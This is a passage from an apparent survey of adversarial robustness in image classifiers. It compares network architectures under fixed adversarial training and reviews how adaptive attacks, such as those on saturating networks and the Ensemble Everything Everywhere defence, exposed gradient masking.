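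An architecture can add less accuracy as networks become more accurate, even if it keeps saving the same share of compute. Suppose it halves the compute needed to reach any given accuracy. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, it would add 1.9 percentage points to a network at 60% accuracy but only 0.8 points to one at 74%, because each further point takes more compute as accuracy nears its ceiling.

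## How much architecture changes robustness when training is held fixed

To measure how much an architecture contributes, researchers have to keep everything else the same, and most published comparisons don't. A new network usually differs from its baseline in size and training recipe as well as structure, and changing the recipe alone can affect robustness more than most architectural changes do. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 in four ways. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 48.45% with standard adversarial training, 50.30% with MART (a loss that emphasises misclassified images), 51.79% with TRADES and 61.66% with one million synthetic images. If researchers trained a new architecture with the synthetic images and its baseline with standard adversarial training, they could mistake a 13-point gain from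 training for an effect of the architecture.

Size is also hard to match. Two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation, because a layer that works on a large feature map applies its weights at more positions. Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. The most useful studies use one training recipe, match size as closely as possible and repeat each run with several seeds.

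### Training every network in a search space

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained every distinct network in a small search space called NAS-Bench-201. Its cells have six edges, and each edge can be a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or no connection. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 networks. They trained each network for 50 epochs against seven-step PGD at 8/255, with three seeds on each of three datasets. The roughly 58,000 runs took about 107,000 GPU hours. The resulting table of accuracies, NAS-RobBench-201, lets researchers test a search method by looking up results instead of training networks.

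Wu and colleagues report that accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 40% to 70%. The 70% figure seems to be for a perturbation budget of 3/255, where the best network scores 69.8%. At 8/255, the same network scores 53.7% under FGSM and 48.2% under 20-step PGD.

The 30-point range overstates how much the choice of architecture matters to a designer, because it includes networks that are poor classifiers. All the networks were trained with the same recipe, but they differed in size because convolutions have weights and the other edge options have none. The best network with no empty edges reached 48.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The best with two empty edges reached 47.1%, and the best with four reached only 31.9%. The network with four empty edges also had a clean accuracy of only 53.2%, compared with 79.5% for the one with none.

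Across the whole space, ranking the networks by clean accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy under PGD. Spearman's rank correlation between the two is 0.985, where 1 means identical rankings. The rankings agree less closely among the top networks, which are the ones a designer would choose from.

Wu and colleagues also compared their results with *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), an earlier dataset that covers the same networks after ordinary training. PGD accuracy after adversarial training had a correlation of 0.970 with clean accuracy after ordinary training, but only 0.382 with PGD accuracy after ordinary training. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy on unaltered images is therefore a better predictor of its robustness after adversarial training than its accuracy under attack.

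The benchmark also shows that a search can gain little in this space. Wu and colleagues ran three search methods 100 times each, allowing 150 look-ups per run. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen networks under PGD at 8/255.

| Search method | Guided by clean accuracy | Guided by PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% |
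| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% |

Random search comes within about one point of the best network in the space, which scores 48.2%. Searching for robustness instead of clean accuracy adds at most 0.3 points. AdvRush chose a network that scores 33.0% and DARTS chose one that scores 21.3%, both far worse than random search. Their clean accuracies were also low, at 58.7% and 33.2%. AdvRush did much better in the larger DARTS space, so its failure may be specific to this space.

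The ten most robust networks mostly use 3 × 3 convolutions, with a skip connection on the fourth edge. This pattern is simple enough to state as a rule, but establishing it required the full benchmark.

### What the neural tangent kernel theory predicts

Wu and colleagues also derived a theory of how architecture affects accuracy after adversarial training. Like Feng and colleagues' zero-cost proxy, it uses the neural tangent kernel, which compares how a network responds to pairs of images. If K is the kernel matrix for the training images and y lists their labels as +1 or −1, the theory's bound on test error grows with yᵀK⁻¹y.

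For one image from each class, with kernel entries of 1 on the diagonal and c elsewhere, the expression equals 2/(1 − c), which is 4 when c is 0.5 and 20 when c is 0.9. A larger c means the network's responses to the two images are more alike, which makes it harder to learn different labels for them. An attack that makes the network respond more similarly to images from different classes would raise c.

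If training gives clean images a weight of 1 − β and adversarial images a weight of β, the kernel for clean accuracy is

K_all = (1 − β)²·K + β(1 − β)·(K̄ + K̄ᵀ) + β²·K̂.

Here K compares clean images with each other, K̂ compares attacked images with each other, and K̄ compares clean images with attacked ones. The kernel for robust accuracy has the same form, but replaces clean images with attacked ones and attacked images with twice-attacked ones. When β is 1, as in ordinary adversarial training, the bound on clean error depends on attacked images and the bound on robust error depends on twice-attacked images.

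Activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes all change the kernel, so the kernel could help rank networks before training. In the benchmark, kernels computed from attacked images predicted accuracy better than kernels computed from clean ones. But the theory gives only an upper bound on error, and only for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. The experiments also use the kernel's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of its smallest eigenvalue, which the theory uses. A larger norm does not guarantee a larger smallest eigenvalue, and neither does a larger average entry, the measure Feng and colleagues used.

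KNAS, a search method that uses this norm on attacked images, chose a network with 47.2% accuracy under PGD. Random search did about as well, but it used the accuracies of 150 trained networks, so the kernel's practical benefit here is avoiding that training rather than finding better networks.

### Block structure in residual networks

NAS-Bench-201 varies the cell but fixes the number of cells and their width. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) varied depth and width as well as the building block. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, whose blocks each have a skip connection around them. By default, they trained each network for 100 epochs with TRADES at 8/255.

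For the block, they started with WideResNet's basic design, which has two 3 × 3 convolutions. They found that normalisation and activation should come before each convolution, not after it. They then made four changes in turn:

- a bottleneck block, which reduces the number of channels, applies one 3 × 3 convolution and restores the channels;
- four parallel convolutions in place of the single 3 × 3 one;
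- a hierarchy of convolutions, in which each group of channels receives the previous group's output;
- a squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module, which rescales each channel by a factor computed from the average activations, with a skip connection around the module.

The table gives accuracy under a 40-step attack at 8/255, with the standard deviation across repeated runs. The networks are large and closely matched, with 262 to 270 million parameters and about 39 billion operations per image.

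| Block | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.52% ± 0.13 | 27.24% ± 0.15 |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% ± 0.10 | 28.61% ± 0.17 |
| + parallel convolutions | 55.53% ± 0.26 | 28.80% ± 0.18 |
| + hierarchical convolutions | 56.94% ± 0.27 | 29.65% ± 0.14 |
| + SE with skip connection | 57.78% ± 0.09 | 29.91% ± 0.15 |

The full redesign gained 3.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.67 on CIFAR-100, many times the variation between runs. The gains from some individual steps are less certain, such as the 0.19 points from parallel convolutions on CIFAR-100. Without a skip connection around it, the SE module lowered the bottleneck network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.55 points.

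### Rules for depth and width

A WideResNet has three stages, and the feature map shrinks between them. Huang and colleagues trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in each stage and 512 with different widths. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably improve robustness. Networks with the same total computation could differ substantially in robustness, depending on which stages had the extra capacity.

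The best networks had a small last stage. Huang and colleagues recommend a ratio of 2:2:1 for the number of blocks across the three stages and 2:2.5:1 for the width factors. They also found that, at fixed computation, robustness peaked when the ratio of total blocks to total width factors was 7:3.

WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks and a width factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so its ratio of total blocks to summed width factors is 12:30. A redesign with similar computation has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in the three stages and width factors of 5, 7 and 3, for a ratio of 35:15. Huang and colleagues report that this deep, narrow network was more robust than WideResNet-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs eight times the computation. For these networks, the distribution of layers mattered more than a large increase in size.

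### Smooth activations, batch normalisation and weight decay

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the gains from smooth activation functions hold across training recipes. They found it crucial to exclude batch normalisation's parameters from weight decay. Batch normalisation standardises each channel, then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift.

The formula for SiLU suggests why this matters. If the shift is zero, applying SiLU after the scale gives

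SiLU(γx) = γ · x·s(γx),

which is γ times the scaled SiLU function with α = γ. Weight decay shrinks γ, so it also lowers the function's curvature and makes it closer to a straight line. ReLU(γx) is just γ·ReLU(x) for positive γ, so its shape does not change. An experiment that applies weight decay to γ may therefore be comparing ReLU with a much flatter function than its designers intended.

Even with this corrected and weight decay tuned separately for each function, ReLU beat SiLU, softplus and GELU in most combinations of dataset and network size. SiLU did better with longer training (400 epochs), larger batches and weight averaging. Whether a smooth function improves robustness therefore depends partly on how the network is trained, which helps explain the mixed results on CIFAR-10.

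### Redesigning ResNet-50 step by step

Peng and colleagues looked for design rules on ImageNet, where experiments are slower but the images are more realistic. They changed ResNet-50 in four steps, keeping it between 25.7 and 26.2 million parameters, and used the same fast adversarial training for every version. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, with the standard deviation over three training runs, each evaluated three times.

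| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% ± 0.15 | – |
| + new depth and width | 57.85% | 33.87% ± 0.10 | +3.28 |
| + new first layers | 58.00% | 34.90% ± 0.31 | +1.03 |
| + SE modules | 60.22% | 36.43% ± 0.17 | +1.53 |
| + SiLU in place of ReLU | 62.02% | 39.65% ± 0.27 | +3.22 |

The first step again favours deep, narrow networks with a small last stage. Peng and colleagues divided the number of channels by the number of blocks in each stage except the last, and averaged these ratios. The most robust networks had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50. Their redesign has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages and an average ratio of about 9. The second step delays one of the early reductions in image size and widens the first layer from 64 to 96 channels.

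Every gain is large relative to the variation between runs, but its size depends on the changes already made. On an unmodified ResNet-50, delaying the reduction gained 2.49 points and widening the first layer gained 1.47, but together they added only 1.03 points after the change in depth and width. SiLU's gain was more stable, at 3.48 points on the original network and 3.22 at the end. This was still much smaller than the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues reported for the same replacement in ResNet-50, also on ImageNet at 4/255.

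With standard adversarial training, the complete redesign raised ResNet-50's AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet from 34.96% to 44.14%. WideResNet-101-2, which has almost five times as many parameters, reached 42.00%. Models with equal parameter counts can still differ in computation, so some of the gain could come from more computation per image.

On CIFAR-10, the benefit of the same design rules depends heavily on the training recipe. For WideResNet-28-10, the rules added 3.51 points with standard adversarial training, 0.51 with MART, 0.31 with TRADES and 3.45 with one million synthetic images. Huang and colleagues' redesign added 2.76 points to the same baseline with TRADES. The difference may arise because their redesign kept ReLU, which worked better than SiLU with TRADES.

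Peng and colleagues also produced the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 that once held the RobustBench record. Their redesign added 1.31 points with one million synthetic images but only 0.38 with 50 million. The 50-million-image baseline already used SiLU, so the smaller gain reflects only the redesign's other changes.

### Comparisons without adversarial training

Two studies compare more varied architectures, but mostly after ordinary training. In *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues tested hand-designed networks and networks found by architecture search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five hand-designed networks scored 20.0% to 26.2% under ten-step PGD, while the five searched ones scored 3.2% to 11.1%. The order mostly reversed under one-step FGSM, where the best searched network scored 66.1% and the best hand-designed one scored 53.5%.

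These results do not show which type of architecture is more robust. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights where they could and otherwise followed each network's own training protocol, so training differed between networks. The PGD scores are also surprisingly high for undefended networks, since a strong attack at 8/255 usually reduces their accuracy to nearly zero. The attack may have worked better on some networks than others.

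In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried to align the training recipes for 49 hand-designed networks on ImageNet. WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3 had similar clean accuracy and almost the same number of parameters, but scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them, were generally more robust to attack than convolutional networks, but less robust to natural corruption.

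The training setups differed only in the optimiser. Convolutional networks used SGD, but transformers used AdamW because they failed to train with SGD. Switching MobileNetV3 to AdamW raised its accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. However, AdamW usually made ResNets less robust, so it does not simply explain the transformers' lead.

More importantly, the low correlation in NAS-RobBench-201 suggests that such rankings may not hold after adversarial training. For example, a deeper last stage improved robustness in networks that Tang and colleagues sampled from normally trained supernets, but Huang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that the last stage should be small in adversarially trained networks.

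### Transformers and ConvNeXts need different recipes

A common recipe can also be unfair, because one that works for ResNets may train other architectures badly. Peng and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, with the same fast adversarial training as ResNet-50. They also list published results for recipes designed for particular networks. The last column of the table shows results from standard adversarial training for both versions of ResNet-50 and from specialised recipes for the others. All results are for ImageNet at 4/255.

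| Network | Parameters | Fast recipe, ten-step PGD | Longer or specialised recipe, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26M | 39.7% | 44.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 10.5% | 41.6% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 28M | 18.5% | – |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 26M | – | 41.8% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 22M | – | 35.5% |

ConvNeXt-T looks like a very poor architecture under the fast recipe, but with a suitable recipe it beats the standard ResNet-50 by more than six points, even under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results under fast training to differences in optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a large vision transformer failed to converge when they combined standard adversarial training with the heavy augmentation such networks normally use.

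For a practical choice between families, it is fairer to train each one with a recipe that suits it and similar tuning and compute. The published results don't quite do that. The redesigned ResNet-50 scores about 2.4 points higher than ConvNeXt-T and XCiT-S12, but the recipes differ too much to credit the whole gap to architecture. At about 46 million parameters, the gap narrows to about one point, with a redesigned ResNet-101 at 46.26% and XCiT-M12 at 45.24%.

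On CIFAR-10, the redesigned WideResNet-34-12 from Peng and colleagues reached 51.78% robust accuracy with standard adversarial training and 65.71% when trained with one million synthetic images. They report that it is much more robust than the transformers, but this compares the 65.71% result with 57.58% for XCiT-L12.

A feature of one family may still be useful in another. ConvNeXt and many transformers begin by cutting the image into non-overlapping patches. When Peng and colleagues used this kind of first layer in ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD was 31.68%, compared with 33.08% for overlapping convolutions that shrink the image more gradually. Making the patches overlap as much as possible raised accuracy to 33.20%, so overlap seems to matter more than whether the layer resembles a transformer's.

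### Searched networks against simple rules

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between automatic search and design rules. They enlarged networks from AdvRush and RACL to match WideResNet-28-10's computation, used a version of RobNet that was already about that size, and trained them all with TRADES at 8/255. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy averaged over three seeds.

| Network | Parameters | Operations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
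|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.20 billion | 51.66% ± 0.29 | 25.26% ± 0.06 |
| RobNet | 33.3M | 5.10 billion | 47.48% ± 0.04 | 23.69% ± 0.19 |
| RACL | 32.5M | 4.93 billion | 51.37% ± 0.11 | 25.65% ± 0.10 |
| AdvRush | 32.6M | 4.97 billion | 52.90% ± 0.11 | 25.27% ± 0.02 |
| Huang and colleagues' design | 19.2M | 5.11 billion | 54.42% | 26.75% |

Most of the advantage that searched networks had over ResNet-18 disappears here. AdvRush beats the ordinary WideResNet by 1.24 points on CIFAR-10, more than seed variation easily explains, but the two are level on CIFAR-100. RACL is slightly behind on one dataset and slightly ahead on the other, and RobNet is clearly worse on both. The network built from simple rules beats every searched network, leading AdvRush by 1.52 points on CIFAR-10 and RACL by 1.10 on CIFAR-100.

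Peng and colleagues' rules do not show the same advantage over search. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, their redesigned WideResNet-28-10 reached 52.10%, and they list AdvRush at 52.08% with slightly fewer parameters. In these two comparisons, simple rules match or beat search, depending on the rules. Neither comparison includes ARNAS, which did better than AdvRush in its designers' own tests.

The training recipe creates more uncertainty about the larger gains than the random seed does. Peng and colleagues' changes to one network gained anywhere from 0.31 to 3.51 points on the same dataset, depending on the recipe. The standard deviations across seeds in these studies are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, while the full redesigns usually gain between one and nine. A difference of a few tenths of a point from single runs therefore means little, but a three-point gain repeated over several seeds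 is almost certainly real under the recipe used.

The comparison also isn't entirely fair to architecture search. Once a searched network is enlarged, it is no longer the one the algorithm selected. Huang and colleagues also derived their rules from more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks, which took far more computation than AdvRush's search. Finally, the searches varied only the cell, while people chose the depth, width and activation function. An algorithm that could vary those too might find the same rules, or better ones.

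## Whether the gains survive attacks adapted to the defence

The comparisons that held training fixed mostly used PGD or AutoAttack, which run the same way against every network. An attacker who knows the architecture can often do better by working around the component that makes a standard attack fail. This matters most for networks with unusual components, because a component that stops a standard attack may make the network more robust or only hide its gradients. An early dispute over a neuron-inspired defence shows how large the gap between standard and adapted attacks can be.

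### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) based the defence in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* on dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals. Many parts of a dendrite behave like switches that are either firmly off or firmly on, so only tens or hundreds of inputs can add up linearly. An attack on a linear score relies on thousands of small changes adding up, which such switches might prevent.

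To make artificial units behave like switches, Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss. For units with a sigmoid activation function s and input h, the penalty is

λ × the sum over all units of s(h)·(1 − s(h)).

Each term is the slope of the sigmoid at h, so the penalty is smallest when every unit is saturated, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1 and barely responds to its input. The penalty changes training, but the defence works through the activation functions.

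On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a saturated convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy under FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.25, compared with 83.83% for an adversarially trained network and 5.62% for an undefended one. The saturated network was trained without adversarial examples, and its clean accuracy was almost unchanged.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, offered a simpler explanation. They trained their own saturated networks and found that more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero. The others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, which suggests rounding error. For 97.9% of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so FGSM did not change the image. It succeeded on 62% of the rest.

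The zero gradients come from the limits of computer arithmetic. If a sigmoid unit has an input of 4,000, its output is rounded to exactly 1 and its slope to exactly 0. Dividing the input by 1,000 gives an output of 0.982, still close to 1, but a slope of about 0.018. Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient on a copy of the network with its inputs scaled down in this way, then tested the resulting images on the original saturated network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar correction to a saturated ReLU network lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

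Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks. But their reproduction closely matched the reported behaviour, including the resistance to ordinary FGSM. Nayebi and Ganguli had also argued that their networks were robust because the output changed little as the image changed. They measured this with Fisher information, which is calculated from derivatives, so the same numerical problem could have made the networks look less sensitive than they were.

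### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more elaborate defence, after researchers had developed standard checks for misleading gradients. Eye movements inspired the design. Even when people stare at one point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. The smallest cover about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), while the centre of the eye can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest jumps shift the image noticeably on the retina. Larger eye movements also change how sharp and colourful an object looks.

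Microsaccades are usually thought to stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that they also make vision more robust, because people classify a stream of slightly different views, whereas a network classifies one still image.

Their defence gives the network several views at once. It shrinks a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, keeps a copy at full size, and enlarges the small copies again. Leaving out some smaller random changes, the copy at width d is

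enlarge(shrink(x, d) + noise) + more noise.

The defence also shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then stacks the four copies into one input with 12 channels instead of the usual three. Shrinking the image removes most of a fine-grained perturbation, as a blur would.

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers still identified a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle and late ones. A vote among the layers might therefore be harder to attack than the last layer alone.

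However, the experiment's attack targeted only the final layer, so it was not optimised to change the other layers' predictions. The result shows that fooling one layer does not automatically fool the rest, but it does not rule out a single perturbation that fools most of them together.

### CrossMax and its reported results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers' scores with a method they call CrossMax rather than averaging them, which would let one badly fooled layer decide the result. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all the scores for that class, and then takes the kth-highest score for each class.

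In this example with three layers and k = 2, the scores are for dog, cat and car, in that order. An attack has fooled layer C.

| Layer | Original scores | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| B | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
| C | 1, 0, 12 | −11, −12, 0 | −11, −10, 0 |

The original scores average 3.3, 1.3 and 4.7, so a simple mean would choose car. CrossMax takes each class's second-highest value from the last column, which gives 0, −1 and −3, so it chooses dog.

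Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, and tested it at 8/255 against the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. In the table, a self-ensemble is one network that combines its layers' predictions using CrossMax.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
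| Self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| Three self-ensembles with light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

The best published results at the time were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, both from adversarially trained networks. Three self-ensembles reached 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and beat the CIFAR-100 result without adversarial training. But the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 71.88% figure has a standard error of about four points.

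To check for gradient masking, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the last step of CrossMax with a simple mean in a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training, and attacked each version directly. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% with CrossMax to 39.06% with the mean. They took the remaining accuracy as evidence that CrossMax was probably not masking gradients. But the version with the mean still had all the random noise, which could mask gradients by itself.

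### What an adapted attack found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first repeated the AutoAttack test on networks they had trained with the defence's official code. The networks scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, consistent with the results in the code's repository.

They then plotted how the loss changed as they moved an image in two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example. The surface was full of sharp spikes, so the slope at one point was a poor guide to where the loss was higher. When they fixed the random choices, most of the spikes disappeared, which shows that the randomness had caused them, but one large dip remained. Averaging the loss over many random choices partly smoothed the surface.

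Next they tested the original attack on a problem it should be able to solve. They replaced the network's final layer and trained the new one so that every test image had a nearby image with a different label. An adequate attack should always find such an image, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time. Its failure against the real defence was therefore weak evidence of robustness.

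CrossMax was the other problem. In the example above, small changes to the scores in layers B and C don't affect the car's combined score, so its gradient passes only through layer A, even though an attacker could also make progress by changing the score in layer B. A simple mean would include the effect of every layer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on a version of the network that used a mean instead of CrossMax, then tested them on the real defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these perturbations should mostly have failed. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs. Each attack in the fourth to sixth rows builds on the one above it.

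| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop in robust accuracy came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbations. Plain PGD had already been a more effective attack than AutoAttack, which is a warning sign because AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD.

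The final figures come from only 100 images, but their sampling error of about three points is far too small to explain falls of 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. The defence still does better than an ordinary network, whose accuracy at this budget is close to zero, but most of its apparent robustness came from the failure of the original attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test the versions with adversarial training because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Their results therefore do not show how much of the reported 78.13% is real.

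### The evaluators' own error

The first version of this evaluation reported that the defence had almost no robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255, because it ran in rounds and applied the limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. It could reach 160/255 with the default 20 rounds, although Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbations as about ten times too large.

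This error undermined the result because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its perturbations stay within the budget. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and corrected it in their revised report. They now save the attacked images and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the defence. The revised report also includes an attack from a second team's independent evaluation of the defence. That attack alone lowered accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, so the conclusion no longer depends on one team's code.

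Fort replied that the evaluators had attacked a demonstration version. He tested a stronger version, which combines all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. This figure could be too high if his attack was weaker than the revised attack. Even if the figure is correct, it is less than half the 48.16% in the original paper and well below the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained network at the time.

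He also argued that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the network had. Bartoldson and colleagues collected human judgements that also support this, but in their data an attack made only about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid. That attack was on a different network, which still classified nearly three-quarters of the test set correctly. Changed labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall to 10.9%.

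### Why image-like gradients did not prove robustness

Part of the early enthusiasm for the defence came from its gradients, which produced changes that people could recognise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise the defended network's score for "apple", the result looked like an apple. The same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like random noise. Another attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network will be robust if the attacks on it usually make sense to people.

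Many adversarially trained networks do have gradients like this, but the reverse need not hold. The grey-image experiment did not limit the perturbation to a small size, and the pear experiment allowed changes of up to 128/255. Both show that one large, recognisable change can alter the classification, but neither rules out that smaller, perhaps unrecognisable changes can do the same.

Another experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggests where the recognisable shapes came from. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, none of which had the defence, using perturbations built from patterns at many resolutions and adding noise and small shifts during the attack. The results again looked like the target class. These operations therefore seem able to produce image-like perturbations without making a network robust. The defence builds similar operations into the network, so its gradients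 could look meaningful for the same reason.

One of Zhang and colleagues' successful perturbations turned a cat into a dog and was easy to interpret, but others were not. They note that an earlier defence called ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but proved only slightly robust.

### Which changes are likely to hide gradients

Smooth activation functions carry less of this risk than noise or non-differentiable filters. Experiments by Xie and colleagues suggested that smooth functions tend to give an attacker more useful gradients.

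Smoothness alone does not guarantee usable gradients. The sigmoid is smooth everywhere, but the saturated sigmoid networks had almost none. SiLU and GELU are safer because their slopes approach 1 for large positive inputs, where the sigmoid's slope approaches 0. But a smooth network can still mask its gradients for less obvious reasons. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front-end trained in front of a frozen classifier. The combined network was fully differentiable, and no part of it should have made the gradients vanish. Yet it was unusually resistant to gradient attacks while keeping its accuracy on ordinary images, and the paper gives evidence that gradient masking was the cause.

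Networks found by architecture search mostly use ordinary convolutions, pooling and skip connections, so they rarely need an attack written specially for them. The greater danger is that researchers test them only with weak attacks. Such tests would have hidden the weakness of ABanditNAS.

Components that add noise or switch abruptly between values need more specialised tests. In these tests, the gap-junction filter lost all its robustness, MeanSparse lost slightly more than it had gained, and the bilateral filter with noise kept part of its gain under EoT. The size of the drop can be misleading, because adversarial training still protects a classifier when an attack gets past the added component. This is why MeanSparse's accuracy fell only slightly when it lost its whole gain.

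### Checks on the V1 front-ends

VOneNet has the same kind of risk, because its robustness depends heavily on noise. Dapello and colleagues therefore attacked the complete network, including the VOneBlock. The block's random draws do not depend on the image, so gradients can pass through the noisy responses in the usual way. They averaged gradients over the noise and ran several of the standard checks. More PGD steps always made the attack stronger, and accuracy fell steadily to 0% as the budget grew.

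These results show that the gradients contain useful information, but they can't rule out partial masking, a risk Popovic and colleagues raised for noisy defences in general. VOneNet kept part of its gain with the noise switched off, and that part is stronger evidence because randomness can't have disrupted the attack. Dapello and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the noise making the attack less effective.

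Piper and colleagues repeated and extended these checks for EVNets, using 500 images. PGD stopped improving after about 32 steps, and their main tests used 64. Averaging 64 gradients instead of 10, at an L∞ budget of 1/255, lowered accuracy only slightly for both VOneNet and the EVNet. This is reassuring, because the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere depended on averaging enough gradients and kept improving up to about 100.

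The EVNet evaluation used only versions of PGD as attacks, which is still an important limitation. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would help show whether PGD had missed adversarial examples. Computing perturbations on a noise-free copy of the network and testing them on the noisy one would also help, and is similar to how Zhang and colleagues worked around CrossMax.

A separate study, *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023), did include AutoAttack. It replaced the first layer of a small three-layer network with the VOneBlock and trained the network on CIFAR-10. The unmodified network had no robustness, while the version with the VOneBlock had a small amount that the paper describes as genuine. Adversarial training did much better. The network was far smaller than the ResNet-50 in the original experiments, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

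The study also replaced the VOneBlock with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of mathematical filters that respond to patterns at several scales but do not model V1. With simple Gaussian noise, this front-end was much more robust than the VOneBlock. Noise was essential in both cases. These results suggest that the part of the V1 front-end's gain that survives attack depends more on combining noise with suitable filters than on copying the brain.

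## Whether the gains hold at larger perturbation budgets

Even an attack designed for a particular defence tests it only up to some perturbation budget, and a gain that is real at that budget can disappear at another. Most of the tests so far went up to 8/255 on CIFAR or 4/255 on ImageNet, while the V1 front-ends did best at budgets several times smaller.

### Robust accuracy as a curve

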